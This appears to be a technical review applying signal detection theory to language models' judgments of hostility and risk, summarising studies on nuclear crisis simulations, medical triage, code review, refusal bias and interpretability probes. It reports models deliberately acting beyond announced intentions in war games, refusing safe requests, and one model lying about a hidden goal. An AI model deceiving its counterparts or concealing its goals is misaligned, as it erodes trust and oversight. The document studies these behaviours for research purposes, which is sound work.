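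The most relevant experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival powers in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one. The side whose action was replaced was told about the accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

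There were 46 such accidents. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Payne reports that opponents read the accidents as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote of an opponent with "a consistent escalation bias with low reliability of immediate signaling". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

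The quotations show that models made false alarms, but not that they had a low criterion. Deliberate deception was common in these games. Actions went well beyond the announced intention about 105 times, by a rough count from Payne's figures. Even if these included all 46 accidents, more than half were deliberate. A player who saw only the mismatch, and considered false alarms and misses equally bad, would do best to assume intent every time. Its false-alarm rate would be 100% because it had no evidence to distinguish accidents from deliberate acts.

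The forecasts in Payne's study give a better indication of bias. Before each move, the models predicted the opponent's action on a ladder that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by 55 points on average and GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43, while Claude's average error was 6. The average size of the errors, regardless of direction, was 149 points for Gemini, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 85 for Claude. The first measure roughly corresponds to response bias and the second to sensitivity, but the models faced different opponents and scenarios, so some of the differences may come from the games.

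Payne's full published results may allow a researcher to calculate hit and false-alarm rates, because the records for each turn include the models' written assessments and any accidents. The researcher could take every turn on which an action exceeded the announced intention, classify the opponent's next assessment as "deliberate" or "possibly accidental", and count the accidents judged deliberate and the deliberate actions judged possibly accidental.

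## Experiments that change costs, base rates, instructions or temperature

An experimenter can also keep the evidence fixed and change something that should affect only the decision, such as the penalty for each kind of error, the stated base rate or the instructions. According to signal detection theory, such a change moves the criterion but does not affect sensitivity. If telling an agent how bad a missed attack would be also changed how hostile each act looked to it, developers could not adjust its criterion without side effects.

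The experiments in this section concern patients, software patches, harmful requests and trivia questions, and one also uses a game about finding hidden enemies. None tests whether a model thinks another agent meant harm by a particular act, so they are only a guide to how judgments of hostility might change.

### Emergency triage with stated costs

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health assistant released in early 2026, on case descriptions written by physicians. It recommended hospital for only 48% of the emergencies and for about 10% of the cases that did not need it. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two.

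Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the same cases to test whether such a failure comes from poor diagnosis or from a strict criterion. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health at the time. For each patient, they asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In a separate conversation, they asked for a yes-or-no decision. They repeated the decision question with seven cost ratios, in which a missed emergency ranged from 100 times to one hundredth as bad as an unnecessary referral.

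The probabilities ranked patients very well, with AUCs between .95 and .99 for four models from three companies using high reasoning. When the researchers added borderline and textbook cases and counted borderline patients as emergencies, the AUCs were still between .88 and .94. Without stated costs, the models other than GPT-5-mini caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and had false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

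Stating a cost ratio moved most models along their ROC curves in the right direction. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. The two Claude models always moved in the right direction but less than the stated ratio required, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly moved when they answered without reasoning. Stating the probability threshold instead of the costs gave similar results.

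### Recovering a cost ratio from choices

To check how closely a model followed its instructions, Yamin and colleagues had to infer the costs it was acting on. By the cost rule explained earlier, a model should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds

threshold = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

The researchers used this formula in reverse to infer the cost ratio from the model's referrals. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of patients the model referred at each probability it had reported, and found the probability t at which it referred half the patients. The implied cost ratio is (1 − t) / t.

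Suppose an agent reports the probability that each partner is hostile and separately decides whether to lock that partner out. It locks out 10% of the partners it rated at .10, 50% of those at .25 and 90% of those at .40. Its threshold is .25, so it acts as if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm.

Developers can use the cost ratio to narrow down the cause of Agent Y's low criterion, which they cannot do from c alone. The probability Y reports should already reflect two of the four possible causes, altered evidence and an unusual base rate. If Y reports a 27% chance of hostility for the cases at its turning point, it is accusing partners it considers probably harmless, so the cause must be its costs or its choice of words. If it reports 50%, its costs are ordinary, and developers should look at how it reads the evidence or what base rate it assumes.

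This reasoning needs accurate probabilities, but most of the triage models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often patients needed emergency care. A model that refers patients once it reports a 20% chance of an emergency has an implied cost ratio of 4 to 1. If half the patients it puts at 20% are emergencies, however, it makes the same referrals as a well-calibrated model that treats the two errors equally.

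The implied ratio is also based on the assumption that one threshold describes all of a model's decisions. This was roughly true here, since a single threshold accounted for 80% to 100% of the decisions in most conditions. Without stated costs, the implied ratios all favoured avoiding missed emergencies, but by very different amounts. They also changed with the level of reasoning, as some crossing points did in Dong and colleagues' tests.

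### Was the health assistant only too strict?

Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's failure to its threshold, but its published hit rate of 48% and false-alarm rate of 10% suggest that sensitivity was also a problem. These rates give a strict threshold (c of about +0.7) and a d' of only 1.2. An AUC of .95, the lowest among the four models, corresponds to a d' of 2.3 under the usual assumption of equally wide bell curves.

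| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | 10% |
| d' of 2.3, same false-alarm rate | 85% | 10% |
| d' of 2.3, same hit rate | 48% | under 1% |

If ChatGPT Health had ranked patients as well as the models did and had only been stricter about sending them to hospital, it would have sent almost nobody there unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that it fell below the curve and suggest that it may not have applied a consistent set of costs, which would lower d', as any varying criterion does. The gap was much smaller when they included the borderline cases.

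When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A shift in the criterion alone should raise both rates, so the instruction may also have made the decisions more consistent with the model's own probabilities.

These rates come from only four emergency vignettes. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis were 16 versions of each vignette, with details such as the patient's race and sex changed, so one difficult vignette could change the hit rate by 25 percentage points. The researchers also could not examine the original assistant, because that version is no longer available and its instructions are secret.

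### When stated costs change the probabilities

The researchers in the triage study did not ask the model for a probability after stating the costs. If the costs changed the model's estimate of how likely an emergency was, they would have seen only a change in its decisions. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested for this change in estimated probability in models that review software.

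One experiment used 720 proposed code changes, or patches, for 360 problems in public software projects. For each problem, one patch had passed a set of automated tests and the other had failed. Four reviewers (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5) reported the probability that a patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. One prompt described the two errors as equally bad, with a rejection threshold of 50%. Another described accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, with a threshold of about 9.1%. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including a warning or all-clear from another model.

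The new costs should have changed only the decision, but the reported probabilities also changed, by an average of 14.8 percentage points for DeepSeek, 13.6 for Grok, 16.9 for Mistral and 15.3 for GPT-5.5. These averages ignore direction, so a rise of 15 points counts the same as a fall of 15.

Part of this movement is ordinary variation, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers also repeated some prompts unchanged in a smaller comparison.

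| Reviewer | Average change with new costs | Average change with the same prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 17.4 points | 15.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Grok | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 |

The difference was clearly above zero for every reviewer except DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek's probabilities fell by 6.8 points on average (95% interval 2.4 to 11.1), which is evidence that the costs affected it too, since random rises and falls should cancel out in an average. Mistral's probabilities fell by 7.9 points on average and GPT-5.5's by 9.6, while Grok's average did not change.

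The falls in reported probability are surprising because they worked against the instruction. Suppose a reviewer gives a patch a 15% chance of failing. Under the stricter threshold of 9.1%, it should reject the patch. If the warning about costly failures leads it to report 6% instead, it will accept the patch.

If the reviewers had rejected every patch, they would have lost 1 point per problem, for the good patch. They actually lost between 1.4 points (Grok) and 3.7 (GPT-5.5), so GPT-5.5 must have accepted at least 27% of the bad patches. Kudum and colleagues then applied the strict threshold to the probabilities that the same reviewers had reported when the penalties were equal. This reduced the loss to between 1.0 and 1.13 points, but almost no patches were accepted.

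Mistral's answers suggest one way costs can affect a reported probability. When the other model had given the all-clear, Mistral reported a failure probability exactly equal to the printed threshold in 37 of 80 cases, and it rejected the patch each time. It never reported that number in the matching cases with equal costs. It may have copied the number, or it may have decided to reject the patch first and then reported a probability that justified it. Kudum and colleagues always changed the costs and the printed threshold together, so they could not distinguish these explanations or separate the effects of the two changes.

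A similar effect in hostility judgments would mean that an agent warned about damaging attacks reports a different probability of hostility for the same log. That resembles Balakrishnan's claim that people encode the evidence differently when a signal becomes rarer. But a reported probability is itself a response, so it can change even if the model's internal representation of the log does not.

### A stated base rate should change the probability

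Kudum and colleagues also changed the stated share of failing patches from 50% to 10%, with the costs equal. This change should lower the reported probabilities, because each patch is then less likely to fail. They fell by an average of 20 points for DeepSeek, 24 for Grok, 9 for Mistral and 18 for GPT-5.5.

By Bayes' rule, the change divides the odds of failure by 9. A report of 50% should fall to 10%, one of 80% to 31%, and one of 10% to about 1%. Whether the reviewers adjusted enough therefore depends on their initial reports, which the averages don't show.

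In a hostility test, telling an agent that fewer partners are hostile should lower both the probabilities it reports and the number of accusations it makes. If the agent is instead told that false accusations are more harmful, it should make fewer accusations without changing the probabilities it reports.

### Reconciling the two cost experiments

Stating costs moved decisions along the ROC curve in the triage study but distorted probabilities in the code reviews. These results are compatible because the triage study did not measure probabilities after stating costs. The Claude models may have responded weakly to costs because their thresholds moved too little, or because their probabilities moved in the opposite direction, as GPT-5.5's did in code review. The GPT and DeepSeek models responded closely to costs, which is harder to explain if their probabilities shifted much, because their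 thresholds would have had to shift by just enough to compensate.

Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. When the reviewers judged a good and a bad patch for the same problem, they gave the bad patch the higher failure probability in only 55% to 74% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A model with such weak evidence may be easier to sway. Its probabilities are also more likely to lie near a threshold, where a small change alters the decision.

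The order of information in the prompt could also matter. The triage prompts described the patient before giving the costs, whereas Kudum and colleagues gave the costs before the patch, so the costs could have affected how the models processed the patch. They also asked for the probability and the decision in the same answer, so the models could have made the two agree.

An experimenter could settle this question by asking for probabilities with and without stated costs, with the costs before or after the evidence, and with or without a decision in the same answer. Until someone does this, developers can avoid the problem by asking for a probability without mentioning costs and applying the threshold in ordinary code. Kudum and colleagues tested this approach, combining each reviewer's probability with a score from another model. The approach avoided the large losses, but with a 10 to 1 penalty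 it rejected every patch because the combined score was not accurate enough to identify any patch as safe.

### Do decisions follow stated beliefs?

Asking a model for a probability is useful only if the number is related to its decisions. In the code reviews, Grok, GPT-5.5 and Mistral made the decision implied by their stated probability in 98%, 97% and 88% of cases. DeepSeek did so in only 74%.

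Small models do worse. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from 20 fields, such as loan applications, machine failures and students at risk of dropping out. They first asked for a probability five times and averaged the answers. Then they presented the same case with one of five cost ratios and asked for a probability and a decision together. They expressed each ratio in eight ways, for instance as an insurance premium, a bet or the cost of an intervention.

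When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Random decisions would contradict it half the time. Written reasoning reduced such contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions in three of the larger models, but the smaller ones still had rates of 15% to 50%. A small model's accusations may therefore be a poor measure of how hostile it judges a partner to be.

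The stated payoffs also changed the models' probabilities. To separate this from random variation, Yamin and colleagues used the fact that independent sources of variation add as squares:

shift = √(observed change² − change expected from noise²)

Without reasoning, this produced a shift of 16 to 24 points. These prompts put the payoffs after the evidence, so the order used in the code-review prompts cannot be the only reason costs alter probabilities. However, these researchers, like Kudum and colleagues, asked for the probability and the decision together.

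Kudum and colleagues subtracted the noise directly, which makes the effect of costs look smaller. With the square-root formula, their figures become about 8 points for DeepSeek, 7 for Grok, 10 for Mistral and 11 for GPT-5.5. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes bell-shaped variation, and DeepSeek's remains uncertain because its answers varied so much.

Yamin and colleagues trained the small models to keep their original probability and choose the action it implied. The models then contradicted themselves less and changed their probabilities less, including in fields they had not seen in training. But their decisions got worse when the payoffs came in an unfamiliar form, and their probabilities became less stable when the subject was unfamiliar. A developer who trained an agent this way on loans and machines should therefore check whether its probabilities stay steady when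 the subject is a partner's intent.

The researchers also replaced one or both costs in some prompts with an irrelevant detail. This leaves the threshold unknown, so no decision is justified. When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. An agent that hasn't been told the cost of a false accusation will probably also fail to point out that it is missing.

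### Voting out a hidden enemy

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) came closer to hostility. Part of the experiment used Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the werewolves, who secretly try to eliminate them. Nine language models read transcripts of games up to some point, with only the information available to one player, and judged whether another player was a werewolf. Each judgment could be checked against the roles assigned in the game.

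The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely it was that the player was a werewolf, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out. Some decision questions stated a probability threshold, others gave the payoffs of a bet, and others stated that sparing a werewolf was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times worse than voting out an innocent player. The researchers asked similar questions about kidney disease and about the results of social science experiments.

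Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models. When the researchers inferred the number from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, or the reverse, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of this predictive power.

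GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds are shown, also came closest to the thresholds it was told to use. Weaker models applied different thresholds to the same decision when its wording changed, and often required more certainty to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. For such models, an experimenter should keep the wording fixed when measuring a change in the threshold.

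The researchers also had two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. Given the same evidence, an agent may therefore consider a partner innocent in one run and suspicious in the next. Anyone who compares its probabilities with its verdicts should either collect both after the same reasoning or average over many runs.

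Smolin and Wilder do not report d' or c for the Werewolf votes. But because the roles are known and there are several cost ratios, researchers could use their data to plot hit rates against false-alarm rates and see whether a model moves along one curve as costs rise. The result would still come from a game in which everyone knows that enemies exist, whereas an agent at work must also consider that there may be none.

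### System prompts that ask for caution

Developers seldom give an agent numerical costs. They are more likely to put a general instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before a user's request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured how such instructions affect refusals. They counted refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms.

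The researchers wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering helpfully, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family had vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit prompts with a rule for uncertain cases. They tested 13 models, ten of them on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests.

They measured each effect's size with partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

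| Factor | Effect on c | Effect on d' |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .942 | .914 |
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .188 | .014 (not significant) |

Prompts therefore changed the criterion much more than they changed sensitivity. The average c was .55 with prompts that favoured answering and .30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models had a higher c with the prompts that favoured answering. More specific instructions also made models refuse more readily, with c falling from .51 to .44 to .36.

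But the shift was modest. For a model with a d' of 2.4, about the average here, moving c from .55 to .30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. A cost instruction would have the same effect if it made misses about 1.8 times as costly. Rewording a system prompt may not be enough to correct an agent whose threshold for hostility is far too low.

Some or all of the small effect on d' may reflect a change in criterion rather than sensitivity. Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed that safe and unsafe requests vary equally. If unsafe requests vary more, a stricter criterion raises the computed d' even if sensitivity stays the same. The results fit this explanation, since the prompts that favoured answering had the highest c and a higher d' (2.46) than prompts stressing evidence (2.25) or clarification (2.28). But with a z-ROC slope of .8, a shift of .25 in c changes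 d' by only about .06, so the variation would have to be much more unequal to explain the whole difference.

The measurements have other weak points. A small language model classified the responses and agreed with a human rater on only 69% of a sample of 105. The analysis also counted every response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, including requests for clarification, which were common. Scoring a hostility test this way would treat an agent that asks its partner for an explanation as if it saw nothing wrong. Three of the most capable models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to estimate d' precisely. The main pattern held when the researchers left these models out and when they compared all 13 on the same 28 requests.

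### Temperature changes more than the criterion

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. The model nearly always chooses the most probable word at a low temperature, and often chooses less probable words at a high temperature. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's underlying scores for the words, so it might seem to act like a change in payoffs.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this idea on three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. The evidence score was the average log-probability of the words in an answer, a measure of the model's confidence. Sensitivity was how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones.

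The AUC rose by between .07 and .15 from the lowest temperature to the highest, and c changed too. A change in the criterion alone would have left the AUC the same. The models did not become more knowledgeable, and one answered 59% of the questions in one set correctly at the lowest temperature but only 34% at the highest. Its AUC rose because its wrong answers became easier to distinguish from its right ones by their probability. In experiments on people, payoffs don't change the picture on the screen, but temperature changed the answers whose evidence Cacioli was measuring.

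The two kinds of evidence also had unequal variances. The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, and between .54 and .63 for the two instruction-trained models at a temperature of 1. With slopes this far from 1, d_a is a safer measure than d'.

Cacioli also tried system prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answers, and got different results from Gupta and Tanwisuth. The cautious prompt moved c by at most .11 and lowered sensitivity by .11 to .25. Here, however, c described the probabilities of a model's own words, not a decision it had been told to make. The prompt also led two of the models to refuse 8% to 11% of the questions. A cautious prompt can evidently disturb a model's answers as well as its threshold, at least in small models.

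A hostility test with a one-word verdict is simpler, because temperature can't change the case being judged. If D is the difference between the model's scores for "hostile" and "harmless", and these are the only two answers, the share of "hostile" answers at temperature T is

P(hostile) = σ(D / T)

A higher temperature flattens this curve, but it still crosses one half at D = 0. Suppose for simplicity that every hostile case gives Agent Y one value of D and every harmless case gives it another. Raising T from 1 to 2 would lower Y's hit rate from 93% to 78% and raise its false-alarm rate from 31% to 40%. Its d' would fall from 2 to about 1, and its c would move from −0.5 to about −0.3. Y would look both less perceptive and less biased, although its underlying scores had not changed. Comparisons between two versions of an agent should therefore use the same temperature. If the agent reasons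 before its verdict, temperature also alters the reasoning, so this formula no longer predicts the result.

### What a tenfold cost should do to judgments of hostility

Computed evidence scores make it possible to predict exactly how far a stated cost should shift an agent's turning point. Making misses ten times as costly should lower it by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (a nat is one unit of the natural-logarithm score used earlier for the repeated game). The size of the shift does not depend on the base rate or the agent's sensitivity.

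In the ten-round game, each cooperative move that becomes a defection adds 1.79 nats, so the turning point should fall by 1.3 defections, from 2.3 to 1.0. An agent that follows the instruction will accuse every partner who defects at least once. It will catch 99% of the hostile partners and accuse 65% of the harmless ones, which would be the right policy for the stated costs. An agent whose turning point moves only half as far, by 1.15 nats, acts as if misses had become 3.2 times as costly.

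By contrast, c should fall by 2.3 divided by d', which is 1.15 for the reference agent and 2.3 for Agent X.

The table lists what each manipulation moved in the experiments on language models.

| Manipulation | Source | Criterion or decisions | Sensitivity or reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs stated after the evidence, decision only | Yamin and colleagues on triage | Moved as asked in many models, too little in Claude models, hardly at all in small models without reasoning | Not measured with costs stated |
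| Costs and threshold stated before the evidence | Kudum and colleagues | Decisions worse than rejecting every patch | Probabilities changed by 14 to 17 points, including noise |
| Base rate of failure cut from 50% to 10% | Kudum and colleagues | Not reported | Probabilities fell by 9 to 24 points; a fall was correct |
| Payoffs stated to small models | Yamin and colleagues on coherence | Often contradicted the stated probability | Probabilities shifted by 16 to 24 points beyond noise, without reasoning |
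| Priority of the system prompt | Gupta and Tanwisuth | Moved in all 13 models | Small, inconsistent changes in d' |
| Clarity of the system prompt | Gupta and Tanwisuth | Moved in nearly all models | No reliable change in d' |
| Temperature | Cacioli | Moved | AUC rose while accuracy fell |

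## Evidence from inside the model: motives represented and motives reported

An agent that misreads its partners and an agent that reads them correctly but accuses too readily can have the same c. Researchers can look inside the model to tell them apart. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or word fragment in a text. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read one property from these activations, such as whether a character in a story meant harm. Probes can distinguish answers that read the same. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and a lie for the other, and a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of .995.

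Comparing the probe with the model's answer can show when the model represents hostile intent without reporting it, or reports it without representing it. Of the four possible causes of Agent Y's low criterion, altered evidence and an inflated base rate should raise the probe's hostility score on harmless cases. Unusual penalties for errors or a preference for the word "hostile" could change only the answer. This division is rough because a penalty stated early in the prompt may also affect how the model processes what follows.

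### A threshold that hides what a model knows

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe an extreme mismatch in a logic task. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one change that made it wrong. The model answered "YES" every time.

The model answered "YES" to every conclusion, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 1 and its d' was 0. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of .96. The model's scores for the two answer words also contained most of this information. The score for "YES" minus the score for "NO" had an AUC of .89 and a d' of 1.72. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for all of them, valid or invalid, which is why the answer never changed.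 On average, it was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to "NO".

Moving the switching point, using a single number fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect, raising accuracy to 82%. The examples lowered the average difference to the switching point and largely preserved the ranking of the cases.

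Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information.

| Probe | Difference between answer scores | Diagnosis | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the cases | Separates the cases | The threshold is in the wrong place | Moving the threshold |
| Separates the cases | Does not | The model computes the distinction, but its answer doesn't draw on it | Access to the activations |
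| Does not | Does not | The probe finds no distinction to recover | Nothing at the output |

The first diagnosis fitted the small model best. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about .01 higher than the answer scores' AUC.

Anyone testing an agent for hostile readings should therefore record the scores for both answers whenever the model provides them. An agent that calls all 200 test cases harmless might still score the attacks as more hostile than the accidents, and its yes-or-no answers would not show this.

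A misplaced threshold does not explain every failure. When Villuri and colleagues used the letters A and B for the two answers, the answer scores of the model with 4 billion parameters had an AUC of .03 in one arrangement, meaning that they ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order. Moving a threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking. *Represented but misread* raises the same objection, having found reversed rankings in models' judgments of who wrote a text. Swapping the letters, suggested earlier as a check for response preferences, can therefore introduce another error. An experimenter should first confirm that the AUC is well above .5 with each assignment of the letters.

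The right correction also depends on the prompt. A threshold fitted on one wording was only 63% to 75% accurate on wordings that shifted the scores by two standard deviations.

### What a whistleblower wanted

The most direct evidence about hostile intent comes from a story about a whistleblower. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a newspaper. Readers rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly each of four motives influenced Dr Bauer: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

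*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with 867 people. The models broadly reproduced people's ranking of the physician's moral character across the four endings, but on average they rated intent to harm 1.07 points lower than people did and concern for others 1.13 points higher. The ratings alone could not explain the difference. The models might have represented little malice, or they might have represented it but reported less of it because their training had discouraged accusing someone who reports fraud.

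*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, by Xiaoyan Wu and Fan Shi, tries to separate these explanations in Gemma 4 12B, an open model. In the role of 200 simulated respondents, the model rated each ending, and its ratings of intent to harm were 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people's.

Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive on short texts about 70 everyday events. In one event, Tom tells the landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. The four versions differ only in the last sentence, which says that Tom believes in following rules, worries about the dog, wants the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. Human volunteers agreed with the intended motive in 98% of 560 judgments. The probe for intent to harm also had to handle texts that denied the motive, so detecting words about trouble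 was not enough.

### Two readings on one scale

Wu and Shi took both readings just before the model gave its rating. The internal reading came from the probe, and the expressed reading was the average of the ratings from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

Because a probe's output and a rating have different units, Wu and Shi used the texts about everyday events to put them on a common scale:

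reading = (value for the story − average for texts with the opposite motive) / (average for texts with the motive − average for texts with the opposite motive)

A reading of 1 matches texts that state the motive, and a reading of 0 matches texts that state its opposite. Duty and intent to harm are opposites on this scale, as are concern for others and self-interest. The following readings are for the ending in which Dr Bauer tells the compliance department.

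| Motive | Internal | Expressed | Expressed minus internal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |

For intent to harm, both readings were close to 0, and the interval for their difference included 0. Wu and Shi conclude that the model gave low ratings because it represented little malice. For duty, the model's reported rating was much higher than the represented one. It was even higher than the model's ratings of characters explicitly described as acting from duty. The results were similar when Dr Bauer went to the authorities.

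If an agent represented its partners' intentions normally but exaggerated their hostility in its answers, its readings for intent to harm should look like Gemma's for duty. If it instead misread its partners, both readings should be too high.

Calling suppression "absent" overstates the evidence against it. The difference of −0.12 is at the very edge of its interval, as is the difference of −0.15 for a report to the authorities. These differences correspond to roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the six-point rating scale, while the model's ratings averaged 0.7 points below people's. Suppression might therefore explain up to about half of the gap, but probably not all of it.

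### Would the probe have found malice?

A low internal reading could also mean that the probe doesn't work on this story. Wu and Shi checked this by adding a sentence stating that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. The internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, about the same as for texts that state the motive. A subtler sentence, which only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment, raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the expressed one by 0.20. The probe can therefore detect malice that the story only implies.

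The same check worked less well for self-interest. A sentence about Dr Bauer and Dr Schmitt competing for a position raised the rating by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. The self-interest probe may therefore miss motives that a reader has to infer, so its low readings are less informative.

Wu and Shi also let the model describe motives in its own words, using a similar story about an employee of an insurance company. The model completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending.

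| | Share of answers that named a motive to harm |
|---|---|
| People | 8.5% to 16.3% |
| Gemma, same story | 0% to 1% |
| Gemma, with an irrelevant sentence about an armchair | 0% to 7% |
| Gemma, with a sentence giving Stephan a grudge | 55% to 93% |

So the model readily attributes malice when it has a reason to. No people read the version with the grudge, so we don't know whether 55% to 93% is too low, about right or too high. The model might be more charitable than people towards a stranger and harsher than people towards someone with a known grievance.

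### Shifting the representation

A probe shows that researchers can read a motive from the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Wu and Shi changed the activations, a method known as *steering*. They subtracted the average activations for texts about duty from the average for texts about intent to harm, then added a fraction of the difference to the model's activations while it read the whistleblower story.

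Adding 88% of this difference raised the ratings of intent to harm to the human average. In an earlier test, random changes of similar size mostly stopped the model from giving a number. The ratings therefore depend on something along this direction, but the effect was not specific to intent to harm. The same change raised the ratings of self-interest almost to the human level and further raised the ratings of concern for others, which were already too high.

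The duty rating, by contrast, hardly moved until Wu and Shi had shifted the activations by 80% of the difference in the opposite direction, and then it fell steeply. They take this as further evidence that the excess of duty and the shortage of malice have different origins. But correcting the ratings by steering doesn't prove that a weak representation caused the shortage of malice.

### Low sensitivity, a high criterion or altered evidence?

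Wu and Shi's results cannot give a d', because Dr Bauer, like the laughing teenagers in the paranoia questionnaire, is fictional and has no true motive. Human ratings can't serve as the correct answers either, because people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers, and the model's lower ratings would then be better. The texts about everyday events do have known motives, but state them outright, so a d' from those texts would mostly measure reading comprehension.

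The model could have low sensitivity to hostility. It responded strongly to a grudge, which rules out complete insensitivity, but it might still miss subtler signs of malice.

If the model applied a high criterion at the output, its expressed reading should be lower than its internal one, but Wu and Shi found no clear difference. However, because they put both readings on a common scale, they could miss a general reluctance to report malice, such as the model taking one point off every rating of intent to harm.

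| | Texts stating duty | Texts stating intent to harm | Whistleblower story | Expressed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratings | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.1 |
| One point withheld | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.1 |

The expressed reading stays the same because the ratings that define the scale also fall. So the comparison can detect a particular reluctance to accuse whistleblowers, but not a general reluctance to accuse people.

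There are some signs of such reluctance. In a preliminary check with one simulated respondent, the model's average rating was only 2.06 out of 6 when the story said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. However, the statements were about harming, humiliating or discrediting "others", so the model may have taken the plural literally. In the main experiment, the expressed reading for stories with this sentence about Dr Bauer was only 0.52 for one ending, although the internal reading was at least 0.90 for every ending.

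Altered evidence and a low assumed base rate both fit the low internal reading better than the other explanations do. A model that assigns a low prior probability to malice in whistleblowers should represent little malice in Dr Bauer even if it interprets every detail of the story as people do. An experimenter could test this by stating in the prompt how often whistleblowers act out of spite and checking whether both readings change to match.

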